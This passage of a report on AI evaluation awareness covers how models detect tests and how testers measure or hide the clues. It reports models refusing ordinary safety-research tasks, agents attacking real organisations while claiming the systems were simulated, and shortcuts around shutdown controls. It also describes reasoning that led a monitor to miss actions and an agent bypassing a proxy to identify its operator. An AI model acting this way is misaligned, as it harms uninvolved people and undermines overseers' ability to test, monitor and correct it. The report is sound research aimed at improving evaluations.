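The benchmark summarises a model's performance as an *AUROC*, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment transcript, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. On 413 test transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts, 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than that developer's older ones.

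Needham and colleagues did the first systematic study of this kind in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* reports that they tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and the best score on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95.

*Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report on what appears to be the same project, suggests that the models were reacting to details such as placeholder file names, simplified tools and a folder called `/testbed/`, which made agents' transcripts seem less real to them. Transcripts seemed more real when the requirements changed partway through a task.

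Some of the apparent signs came from how the researchers built the dataset. Formal instructions were associated with real use in the agents' transcripts but with tests in the chats. The researchers think this is because they produced the "real" agent transcripts themselves with the coding tool Aider, whose instructions were formal. A model could therefore do well by recognising Aider, which would not help it recognise deployment anywhere else.

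*EvalDetectBench* measured a similar problem. The six models it compared all rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like deployment, whatever the user had asked for. The model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores for deployment transcripts, when it should have accounted for none. A benchmark whose deployment transcripts came mainly from Claude would therefore make every model look better at detecting tests than it is.

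The answers also depend on the question. On two benchmarks of realistic software and office work, GPT-5.4 almost always called the transcripts evaluations when asked about their origin, but almost never when asked about the motivation behind them. These answers may not conflict, because testers can take a task from real work and use it to score a model.

Any question about tests may also suggest to the model that it is being tested. AUROC partly corrects for this because it depends only on the order of the scores, which wouldn't change if the question raised them all equally. It can't correct for dishonest answers or show whether the model would have thought of a test unprompted.

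False alarms on real work seem to be fairly rare if the question is good. A commenter on the interim report describes trying similar questions on Anthropic's internal Claude Code traffic. Claude Sonnet 4 called 94 of 100 prompts real every time, and the other six looked as if they might have been tests. A differently worded question produced many more false alarms.

### Reading its reasoning

Researchers can instead search a model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. This finds suspicion that nobody prompted, but only if the model writes it down. *EvalDetectBench* reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming. Models that don't reason in writing made such remarks in under 1% of runs, but their behaviour didn't clearly show that they were unaware of being tested.

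These remarks can be common enough to make developers distrust a test. Willison (2025) quotes the *system card* for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's published report on the model and its tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and a false accusation. In all three scenarios, the model had clearly stated that it suspected a test. Anthropic expected that it was also aware of being tested in runs where it said nothing, and didn't trust its behavior to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

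According to *EvalDetectBench*, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model's remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. The increase doesn't show whether the model became better at recognising tests or more inclined to mention them. The paper also cites Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview on the possibility that models recognise a test without saying so.

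Many companies also hide their models' full reasoning. In *SayDo*, summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no suspicion of a test in 603 episodes with a hazard. GPT-6.1 Sol returned reasoning in only 104 such episodes, and it contained no suspicion either. DeepSeek suspected a test in 39% of its episodes, but its full reasoning was visible, so these figures can't show which model was most aware of being tested.

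Even a model's complete reasoning may not mention a test that affects its behavior. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to use type hints more often in tests than in deployment. Type hints are optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a function handles, so they are a harmless sign that is easy to count. The researchers then regenerated the main model's reasoning until they detected no mention of a test. The model still used more type hints in tests than in deployment. The remaining difference was 7.0% for this model and 65.3% for a smaller one.

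Researchers can also measure how likely a model is to mention a test, without waiting for it to do so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how Aranguri calculated the probability that a model would write a test-aware sentence at each point where a new sentence could begin. This method separated tests from deployment with 10 to 100 times fewer runs than counting spontaneous remarks. The difference appeared before the model had written any reasoning, so it came mainly from the prompt.

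### Probing its internal activity

A model represents text internally as lists of numbers. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers to distinguish one kind of text from another, in this case tests from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The probes distinguished the two contexts better in larger models, and the improvement followed a predictable curve.

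A probe doesn't depend on the model's honesty or on what it writes. However, researchers need access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give outsiders. A successful probe shows only that the internal activity differs between the two kinds of text. The model may not use this difference, and the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies tests, such as neat formatting.

### Replaying real work inside a test

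A model may suspect it is being tested because of the task or because of its environment. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* separates these causes by replaying real work inside testing software. It tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 (the "Opus 4.5 preview" below).

The software is based on Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic. In Petri, a second model plays the user and makes up the output of the commands that the tested model runs. AISI recorded Claude Code's requests to Anthropic to learn how the program's tools and instructions worked, then adapted Petri to imitate it.

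The researchers collected real Claude Code sessions from AISI's staff, had a model summarise the task in each, and gave those tasks to the imitation. They also wrote scenarios in which the model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. This gave them three sets of transcripts:

| Transcripts | Task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sessions | Real | Real |
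| Replays | Taken from staff sessions | Simulated |
| Sabotage scenarios | Invented | Simulated |

Staff sessions and replays have the same kinds of task, so a model that can tell them apart must be using cues from the environment. Replays and sabotage scenarios use the same software, so a model that can tell those apart is probably using the task itself.

Most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing when they were shown a staff session and a replay and asked which was more likely to be a test. The Opus 4.5 preview did best, with 62% correct. When the researchers asked about one transcript at a time, models called replays tests about as often as they did real sessions. AISI didn't include GPT-5 in these comparisons.

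Every model in the comparison rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than the staff sessions, often because the situations were so sensitive and the stakes so high. Imitating Claude Code had helped, and Sonnet 4.5 rated the resulting transcripts as less test-like than those from the original Petri 74% of the time, but the tasks themselves were still unusual. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that evaluation awareness in open-weight models depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was.

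AISI also counted how often models mentioned a possible test without being asked:

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 preview | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but in some comparisons it was 2% to 3% more accurate at recognising them when asked directly. So if a newer model makes fewer such remarks, that is poor evidence that it is worse at recognising tests. The remarks are also weak evidence that a model believes it is being tested. AISI counted hypothetical remarks, and models often did the task anyway and later reasoned confidently as if it were real. GPT-5 made no such remarks, but AISI couldn't read its reasoning.

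AISI argues that suspicion caused by the task wouldn't invalidate a test if the model received the same tasks in deployment, because the model would be equally suspicious there. This argument doesn't help much with sabotage scenarios, since few models yet do the kind of work those scenarios involve.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help with the safety research. At least some of these refusals were probably not a reaction to being tested, because staff encountered similar ones in their own work. For example, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text describing the scenarios, saying it didn't want to assist research involving deception.

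The near-guessing result shows that the simulated conversations and command outputs looked realistic, but not that an agent on a real test machine would miss a revealing hostname or certificate. The second model invented the output of every command, so an agent that listed its environment variables would have read plausible made-up values rather than facts about AISI's machines.

Two other features of the study could have affected the numbers. The staff sessions all came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged replays it had produced itself, so a difference in writing style could have raised or lowered its accuracy. In the sabotage scenarios, the second model could also go back and try a different approach if the tested model became suspicious. This made final attempts more likely to be ones in which the tested model hadn't voiced suspicion, so AISI reported them separately.

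### Suspicion and safer behavior in SayDo

A model that recognizes a test might behave better to pass it, deliberately do badly to hide an ability, or take risks because it thinks nothing is real. *SayDo* provides some evidence on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test. It presents each of its 11 hazardous tasks in six settings, ranging from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm.

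Early versions of the tasks presented the hazard immediately, and models often suspected a test. Later versions therefore put one or two harmless tasks before each hazard. In the final version, models that showed their reasoning suspected a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and in 6% of episodes in which they controlled the robot step by step.

Most of the suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model mentioned earlier that acted unsafely in 24% of episodes with suspicion and 39% of those without. The two groups of episodes came from different mixtures of settings:

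| Setting | Episodes with suspicion | Episodes without | Unsafe episodes in this setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about an imagined robot | 67 | 43 | 2% |
| Chat as the robot | 47 | 63 | 1% |
| Photograph of the scene | 36 | 74 | 21% |
| Written plan of commands | 63 | 47 | 49% |
| Step-by-step control, text only | 10 | 100 | 48% |
| Step-by-step control, simulator | 32 | 78 | 80% |

DeepSeek was most suspicious in the first chat setting, where it almost never acted unsafely. If suspicion had no effect within any setting, the mix of settings alone would still produce unsafe rates of about 28% with suspicion and 37% without. That would account for about 9 of the 15 percentage points between the observed rates of 24% and 39%.

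The rest could be an effect of suspicion, or it could have another cause. Some of the 11 tasks may both raise more suspicion and be easier to refuse. A model that happens to think more carefully about a task may be more likely to notice both the hazard and the test, so suspicion and safety would go together even if neither affected the other.

The hazards don't explain why the first chat setting raised so much suspicion. DeepSeek suspected a test there in 61% of the episodes with a hazard and in 80% of those from which the researcher had removed it.

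### Experiments that change awareness

Better evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behavior. Almost all the models tested then mentioned evaluation more often and gave less biased answers.

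This shows that telling a model about a test can change its behavior, but a model that infers the test from a hostname may react differently. The added sentence also told the models that their behavior was being examined, which may have worked as an instruction to be careful.

In the discussion *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment that edited a model's reasoning to remove thoughts about tests. The model then hid its actions from users or developers more often. This suggests that thinking about the test had made the model less likely to act covertly.

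Other experiments have produced differing results on the size of such effects. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added statements of test awareness to the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on their benchmark results. Aranguri and Bloom found that stating such awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. The studies used different benchmarks and models, so both results may be correct.

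Schoen and colleagues changed models' behavior without changing their stated reasoning by training them on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks but never mentioned a test. A researcher who only edited or counted statements about being tested would miss an effect like this.

The clearest evidence that awareness of being tested can control a model's behavior comes from a model trained to have that link. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write type hints in tests, then changed its internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested. The model then behaved in tests as it did in deployment. Because the researchers created the link themselves, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training creates one.

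In AISI's propensity study, Järviniemi and colleagues set 12 features of each scenario at random and collected more than 600,000 runs, so if behavior differed between runs with and without a feature, that feature probably caused the difference. They measured effects as changes in odds, because a rise from 1% to 2% and one from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds. By this measure, the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with people's wishes, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it how independently to act. The study doesn't measure evaluation awareness directly, because whether the run was a test wasn't one of the 12 features.

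The same study warns about a mistake that testers could also make when they try to reduce suspicion. If they keep rewriting a scenario until the agent stops mentioning tests, they will stop at a version that produced few such remarks by luck. When they run it again, suspicion will probably return, even if nothing has changed. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by trying changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

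### When the machine itself changes the result

An agent can behave differently on a test machine than on a customer's machine even if it never considers whether it is being tested. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) gives several examples from the company's own evaluations. For the same request, several models chose Python or Node.js on Linux and Microsoft's .NET on Windows. In an evaluation of which cloud company agents would choose by default, the username was `azureuser`. The agent chose Azure, and the testers couldn't tell whether the username had influenced it.

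Folder names had a similar effect. In folders with names such as `test`, `demo` or `poc` (proof of concept), agents sometimes left out login checks and simplified error handling. This is probably because the names suggested throwaway code, which a programmer might also write carelessly. An agent can conclude that a program is only a trial without concluding that anyone is testing the agent. Microsoft gives no figures for these effects and expects a detailed request to outweigh most of them.

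The available tools also affect how well an agent performs. A programmer's computer usually has software that points out errors as the agent writes code, but a bare test container may not. Without it, the agent will make more mistakes, and someone comparing the results could wrongly conclude that it performed badly in the container on purpose.

Such differences can also affect safety tests. In one *SayDo* task, the operator asks the robot to light a candle just below a curtain. DeepSeek lit it in none of ten episodes when a text report gave the curtain's height, but in all ten when it had to judge the distance using the simulator's camera. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official way to complete a task raised the rate of shortcuts, such as bypassing shutdown controls, by 15.7 percentage points. A tool broken only on the test machines could have a similar effect by accident.

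To separate awareness from these other causes, testers can change one clue at a time and record how the agent behaves and whether it says it suspects a test. In a hypothetical example, an agent leaves out login checks in 40% of runs in a folder called `poc` and in 10% of runs in a folder called `project`, but mentions a test in 5% of runs in each. Stated suspicion can't explain the difference, but the ordinary meaning of `poc` (proof of concept) probably does. The agent could still have recognised the test in the `poc` folder without saying so, and testers could check that only by asking it or probing its internal activity.

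## When an agent mistakes real systems for a simulation

An agent can also mistake real systems for a test environment. In 2026, Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, in some cases after reasoning that those systems were simulated.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six of those runs. Each incident affected a different organisation, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

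In each exercise, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access but didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise. A misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, knew about it.

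The July review missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

The same thing happened to OpenAI in tests that Irregular ran. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and the model mistook the real website for part of the simulation.

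### What each model concluded

| Model in the July report | What it inferred | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The system was real, but in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet might be real, then that it was simulated | Continued until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, then that one system was real and unrelated to the exercise | Stopped |

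Anthropic's two accounts give different reasons for the internal model's change of mind, though both could be true. In July, the company wrote that the model had noticed the system was in a cloud account unconnected with the exercise. In September, it wrote that the model had recognised a real company's name.

The internal model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic wrote in July that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better. It cautioned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. The models had different exercises and different evidence.

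Anthropic later restarted the internal model many times from the point where it had recognised the company, and let it take up to ten more actions each time. The model backed away in only 5.5% of these replays, so it may have backed away in the original run by luck.

Opus 4.7 generally recognized that the company was real but mistakenly believed it had permission to access the company's system. When Anthropic interrupted the run to ask, the model said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that its own access was authorized. Adding a registration record showing that the business was several years old hardly changed the model's behavior. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model interacted with the system from 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

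### The certificates and the date

Mythos 5 correctly noted that the step it was considering would be a real attack if the internet was real, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities and the date was in 2026. The authorities were genuine and the date was correct.

An unfamiliar certificate authority is normal in an imitation internet, because whoever builds one doesn't have the real authorities' keys. But it is also common in a sandbox with real internet access, where an intercepting proxy may replace the certificates or the model may not recognise a genuine authority. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model would fail to recognise the authority in 90% of imitation internets and 60% of sandboxes connected to the real one. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, so an unfamiliar authority would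 be only weak evidence of an imitation internet.

The internal model made a better check by comparing a certificate authority's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its certificate, with the published one. They matched exactly. Although anyone can copy an authority's name, only the authority can sign certificates with its key, so a website certificate that passes this test is strong evidence of a connection to the real internet.

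The date was even weaker evidence, since nearly all real machines and most simulations show the correct date. If 5% of simulations use a false date, the correct date is about 0.95 times as likely in a simulation as on a real machine, which slightly favors the real internet. In a later Anthropic test, a model argued that the certificates should have been dated 2025 because that was the real year.

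The two clues may also have had the same cause. The date and any newer certificates will be unfamiliar to a model whose training data ends before 2026, whether it is running in a simulation or on real systems.

### How the prompt affected the conclusion

The clues seemed convincing partly because the prompt had already made a simulation very probable. It was reasonable to expect a simulation at the start, but the prompt pointed to one without internet access. The invented figures below describe 1,000 runs with this prompt.

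| Situation | Runs at the start | Runs still possible after the agent reaches many working public websites |
|---|---|---|
| Closed network with a few imitation machines | 990 | 0 |
| Real internet, connected by mistake | 8 | 8 |
| Detailed imitation of the internet | 2 | 2 |

The probability of a simulation starts at 99.2% and falls to 20% once the agent has found the public websites. The agent can't use the prompt to choose between the two remaining situations, because the prompt is the same in both. Adding the certificates and the date, with the ratios above, raises the probability only to about 26%.

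Mythos 5 instead stayed confident that it was in a simulation and revised its view of what the simulation contained. After finding several real domains, it called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' automated systems reacted to its actions, it took those systems for scripted parts of the exercise. An agent that assumes a simulation could reproduce anything treats every sign of reality as equally likely in a simulation and in the real world, a likelihood ratio of 1, so no amount of evidence can change its conclusion.

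Anthropic pointed out that cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, so realism isn't clear evidence that a target is real. This is a fair defense of a model that finds one convincing company website, but a much weaker one if the model can also reach working email providers, payment pages and a public software registry, because few testers would build all of these for one exercise.

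### Whether Mythos 5 believed its own reasoning

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed it was in a simulation and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, arguing that Claude should have realised it was in the real world and alerted Anthropic.

Anthropic moved towards this view. On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions, as well as poor operational security. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

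In one test, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each command's output on its own and judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgment for only 1% of its actions. Some of this gap is justified, because the copies hadn't seen the prompt and so had less reason to expect a simulation.

The changes in Mythos 5's answers during the run are harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers soon after it committed to its plan, about 15% by action 250, and almost none when it carried the plan out, even though evidence of a real internet had been accumulating throughout. It also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described its answer as a private note (27% of cases, compared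 with 13%).

Anthropic also edited the transcript just before the model committed to a course of action, then replayed it from there. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same as without them. Only a direct statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

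A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to continue a course of action also affected how the model interpreted new evidence. Tools that examine the model's internal activity showed some signs of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

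Anthropic didn't find a single root cause. It suggests that training may have biased its models towards assuming they are in a simulation, since many training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic had also tried training the model on impossible tasks that rewarded it for stopping, but released a version trained without them, which it now thinks was a mistake.

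Outsiders can check some of this because Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigate for an initial eight weeks with access to staff and other transcripts. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic was separate from this investigation and covered the use of AI in Anthropic's own research.

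### The same error with permitted internet access

An agent can make this kind of mistake without a false statement in the prompt. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access in the test where Mythos 5 targeted two unconnected developers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes reasoning in which the agent corrected its mistake about the date and accepted that the year was probably 2026 and that GitHub was real. It still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

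AISI later replayed the incident with an edited summary of the agent's work so far. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the summary said that the target was a real person unconnected with the evaluation, but this didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Mythos 5 sometimes agreed that continuing would be harmful and then continued. Honest confusion should produce some errors in both directions, but when Mythos 5 justified itself with a false claim about the target, the claim was always that the target was simulated.

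AISI's results look worse than Anthropic's, where a direct statement did stop the original action. The position of the statement may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic put it in the latest output and AISI put it in a summary of earlier work.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident, Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The other models were continuing work that Mythos 5 had started, so the figures don't show how often those models would have reached that point on their own.

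Anthropic also built new simulated exercises to see how models behave from the beginning. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every severely harmful run, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. It was right, so these exercises can't show whether it would have recognised a real system.

### The unequal costs of the two errors

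An agent that treats a simulation as real wastes some effort and may fail its task. An agent that treats real systems as a simulation can harm people who never agreed to take part. The probability at which it should stop therefore depends on the size of each loss. Continuing makes sense only if

probability that the system is real × harm to others < probability that it is simulated × cost of stopping

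If abandoning an exercise wastes $500 and unauthorised access to a real company would cost $1 million, the agent should stop when the chance that the system is real exceeds about 1 in 2,000. An agent that is 99% sure it is in a simulation should still stop, because the remaining 1% chance is 20 times that threshold.

Mythos 5 was less sure than that at one point. When Anthropic asked for the probability that its target was real, the model answered 5%, citing the certificates and the clock. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding despite that risk, the model lowered the figure to 1% or 2% at most. Under the invented costs, even a 1% chance means an expected loss of $10,000 to others, compared with about $500 from stopping, so the model should have reconsidered the action instead of revising the probability.

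If a model is so cautious that it refuses every realistic target in these tests, testers may underestimate what it could do for a criminal and release it with too few safeguards. The operator can avoid most of this problem by listing the systems the agent may attack. The agent can then work at full strength on those systems and leave all others alone, without having to decide which are real. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

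### What an unsure agent can do

An agent that can't tell whether its surroundings are real can still look for actions that would be acceptable either way. Reading a public web page usually would be, but using a stranger's password would not. In five places, Mythos 5 responded to signs that its environment was real by noting that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. None of those steps was itself harmful, but the model was checking whether they would work rather than whether they were acceptable. It could have used the same comparison to identify later steps to avoid.

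The agent also needs to check separately whether it has permission. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real and inferred permission from a shared name and a working connection. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged in every case that it had none. An agent could check this before its first contact with a new system, when it has less earlier work to defend.

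An agent's written belief that it is in a simulation can also mislead the people and programs supervising it. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because reading the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. For the internal model, however, the monitor flagged nothing unless it could read the reasoning, so operators would need to check transcripts with and without the reasoning.

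Finally, an unsure agent needs a way to stop. When Anthropic told the internal model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every replay within four turns of finding that its original target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end its task, but the command to do so failed, as did seven later attempts to give up. It kept looking for the target and gained access to a real organisation's system.

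## Whether the clues can be removed or imitated

Testers who don't want an agent to recognise a test can remove clues from the machine or imitate the clues of real work. They may aim for *secrecy*, where the agent can't name the operator; *realism*, where the test looks plausible to the agent; or *indistinguishability*, where every clue and combination of clues is equally common in tests and in deployment.

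A test environment can hide who runs it without hiding that it is a test, or the reverse. A bare container with random names keeps the operator secret but looks staged. If a bank tests a coding agent on the same machines it uses for real work, the agent can see the bank's name immediately, but the name doesn't indicate a test.

Making a test more realistic can make it easier to distinguish from deployment when deployment itself looks odd. Some of Claude Code's cloud sessions contain an obviously fake GitHub token. A tester who replaced it with a convincing one would make the test more plausible but also easier to recognise as a test.

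| Method | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | Secrecy | One forgotten copy of the old name reveals the operator |
| Minimal permissions | Secrecy | The agent may lack access that its work requires |
| Images shared with production | Indistinguishability | The agent can read production's names and settings |
| Replayed work | Realism | Testers need private records, and outside systems have changed since |
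| Real services with irreversible actions held back | Realism | A gap in the controls can harm outsiders |
| Several versions of one test | Shows how much the clues matter | Many more runs |

### Removing names and access

Neutral names are easy to use, but they remove clues only from the places the operator thought of. AISI put a proxy in front of its internal services so that OpenClaw would see dummy access keys and addresses instead of the institute's own. The agent bypassed the proxy, connected to other services directly and found AISI's domain name in their certificates. Each further round of hardening had a similar result.

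Minimal permissions are more reliable because they don't depend on names. An agent whose login gives it access to only one model can't list the others. However, an agent that has less access in a test than in deployment may fail or take shortcuts it wouldn't otherwise need. The operator can avoid this difference by imposing the same limits in deployment, where they also reduce the damage a mistaken or hijacked agent can do.

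### Why an empty machine is a clue

AISI warns that removing as much detail as possible may not work, because the lack of detail can itself suggest a test. Suppose that 60% of deployments and 60% of tests (invented figures) have a company's domain name in their settings. An agent then can't use the presence or absence of a name to judge whether it is being tested.

If testers delete the name from every test to protect the operator's identity, they create a clue that didn't exist before. All tests then lack a name, compared with 40% of deployments, so a missing name is 2.5 times as likely in a test as in a deployment, and a machine with a name must be a deployment.

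Malware could likewise treat missing AI tools as a sign of an analysis sandbox, a case Sui and colleagues consider.

Testers could try to fill the gap with imitations. In the company name example, they could put an invented company's name in 60% of tests. An agent with internet access might then look the company up and find no trace of it.

### Sharing the harness and improving the script

A test that uses the same image as production has the same packages, versions and leftover files, including those nobody thought to check. Using the same harness also gives the agent the same instructions and tools.

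In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a shared harness helps. They used Petri, in which a model called the *auditor* simulates the user and the machine. They ran the tested model inside Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI, so its instructions, tool descriptions and automatic reminders matched those of real use.

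They also tried to improve the auditor's script through *critique refinement*. Before each step, the auditor drafts an action, and a copy of the tested model explains how to make it look more like deployment. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the model chooses the more convincing version. In the main experiment, the auditor revised each of four drafts twice, and the results were then compared in pairs until one remained.

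The table gives the *realism win rate*, the share of pairs in which a copy of the tested model ranks a test transcript as more realistic than a real one. If the copy can't tell them apart, the rate should be about 50%.

| Tested model | General scenarios, before and after refinement | Coding scenarios, before and after adding a real harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
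| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 1% → 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Both methods helped, and in coding scenarios they helped more together than either did alone. But every figure in the table is far below 50%. The small gains from a real harness suggest that most of the remaining clues were elsewhere, perhaps in the tasks or the invented output.

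Refinement also made audits drift from what they were supposed to test. The drift was greatest for GPT-5.5, whose advice reflected the scenario's aim only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Realism still improved in the scenarios that did not drift.

Making an audit more realistic may also change a model's behavior by changing the audit's content. In the ordinary audits, the harm tended to be explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the refined audits placed the harm inside routine work, the model went along with it, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the refined audits, partly because they no longer included the blunt orders that had led it to take drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. Testers therefore can't attribute all of the change in behavior to reduced suspicion.

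### Replaying real work

Testers who replay real work don't have to invent plausible tasks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply.

OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as evaluations or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as evaluations, and typical giveaways were exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py`. It gave the same label to only 5.38% of real conversations, and the rate for replayed conversations was at most 2.6 times that.

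An agent's work is harder to replay because its commands depend on files and services that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that OpenAI wanted to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the results of commands. This simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier commands and results, and read-only versions of network services.

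OpenAI then showed pairs of real and simulated sessions to a *discriminator*, a model asked to pick the real one. The discriminator picked the simulated session in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

A replay that looks real can still give a wrong prediction. In the ChatGPT study, OpenAI predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. OpenAI found that its largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay and production systems, rather than from changes in what users asked.

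Privacy restricts which work testers can replay. OpenAI left out temporary chats, conversations from its Enterprise service and any with attached files, so the results may not apply to those. Replays are also likely to miss rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

### Real services and several versions

*Evasive Intelligence* recommends *shadow executions*, in which the agent uses services like those in production but the operator holds back irreversible actions. The operator can require approval for these actions or send them to a substitute that accepts requests without carrying them out. An agent that orders a part and then checks the order list may notice that its order is missing, so a convincing substitute has to record what the agent did. An approval step doesn't reveal the test if the operator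 also requires it in real work.

The controls have to cover everything the agent can reach. AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks in the exercise where Mythos 5 targeted two unconnected developers. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems but didn't protect people on the open internet.

Testers can also leave the clues in place and measure whether they change the agent's behavior, by running the same task with different tools, logging and delays. Three features with four settings each already make 64 versions. *Evasive Intelligence* advises testers to report the worst result, but chance can exaggerate it. Suppose an agent acts unsafely 5% of the time in each of ten versions, and testers run each version 20 times. More likely than not, at least one version will show a rate of 15% or higher. Testers should rerun that version before concluding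 that something in it caused the higher rate.

### Google's imitation web

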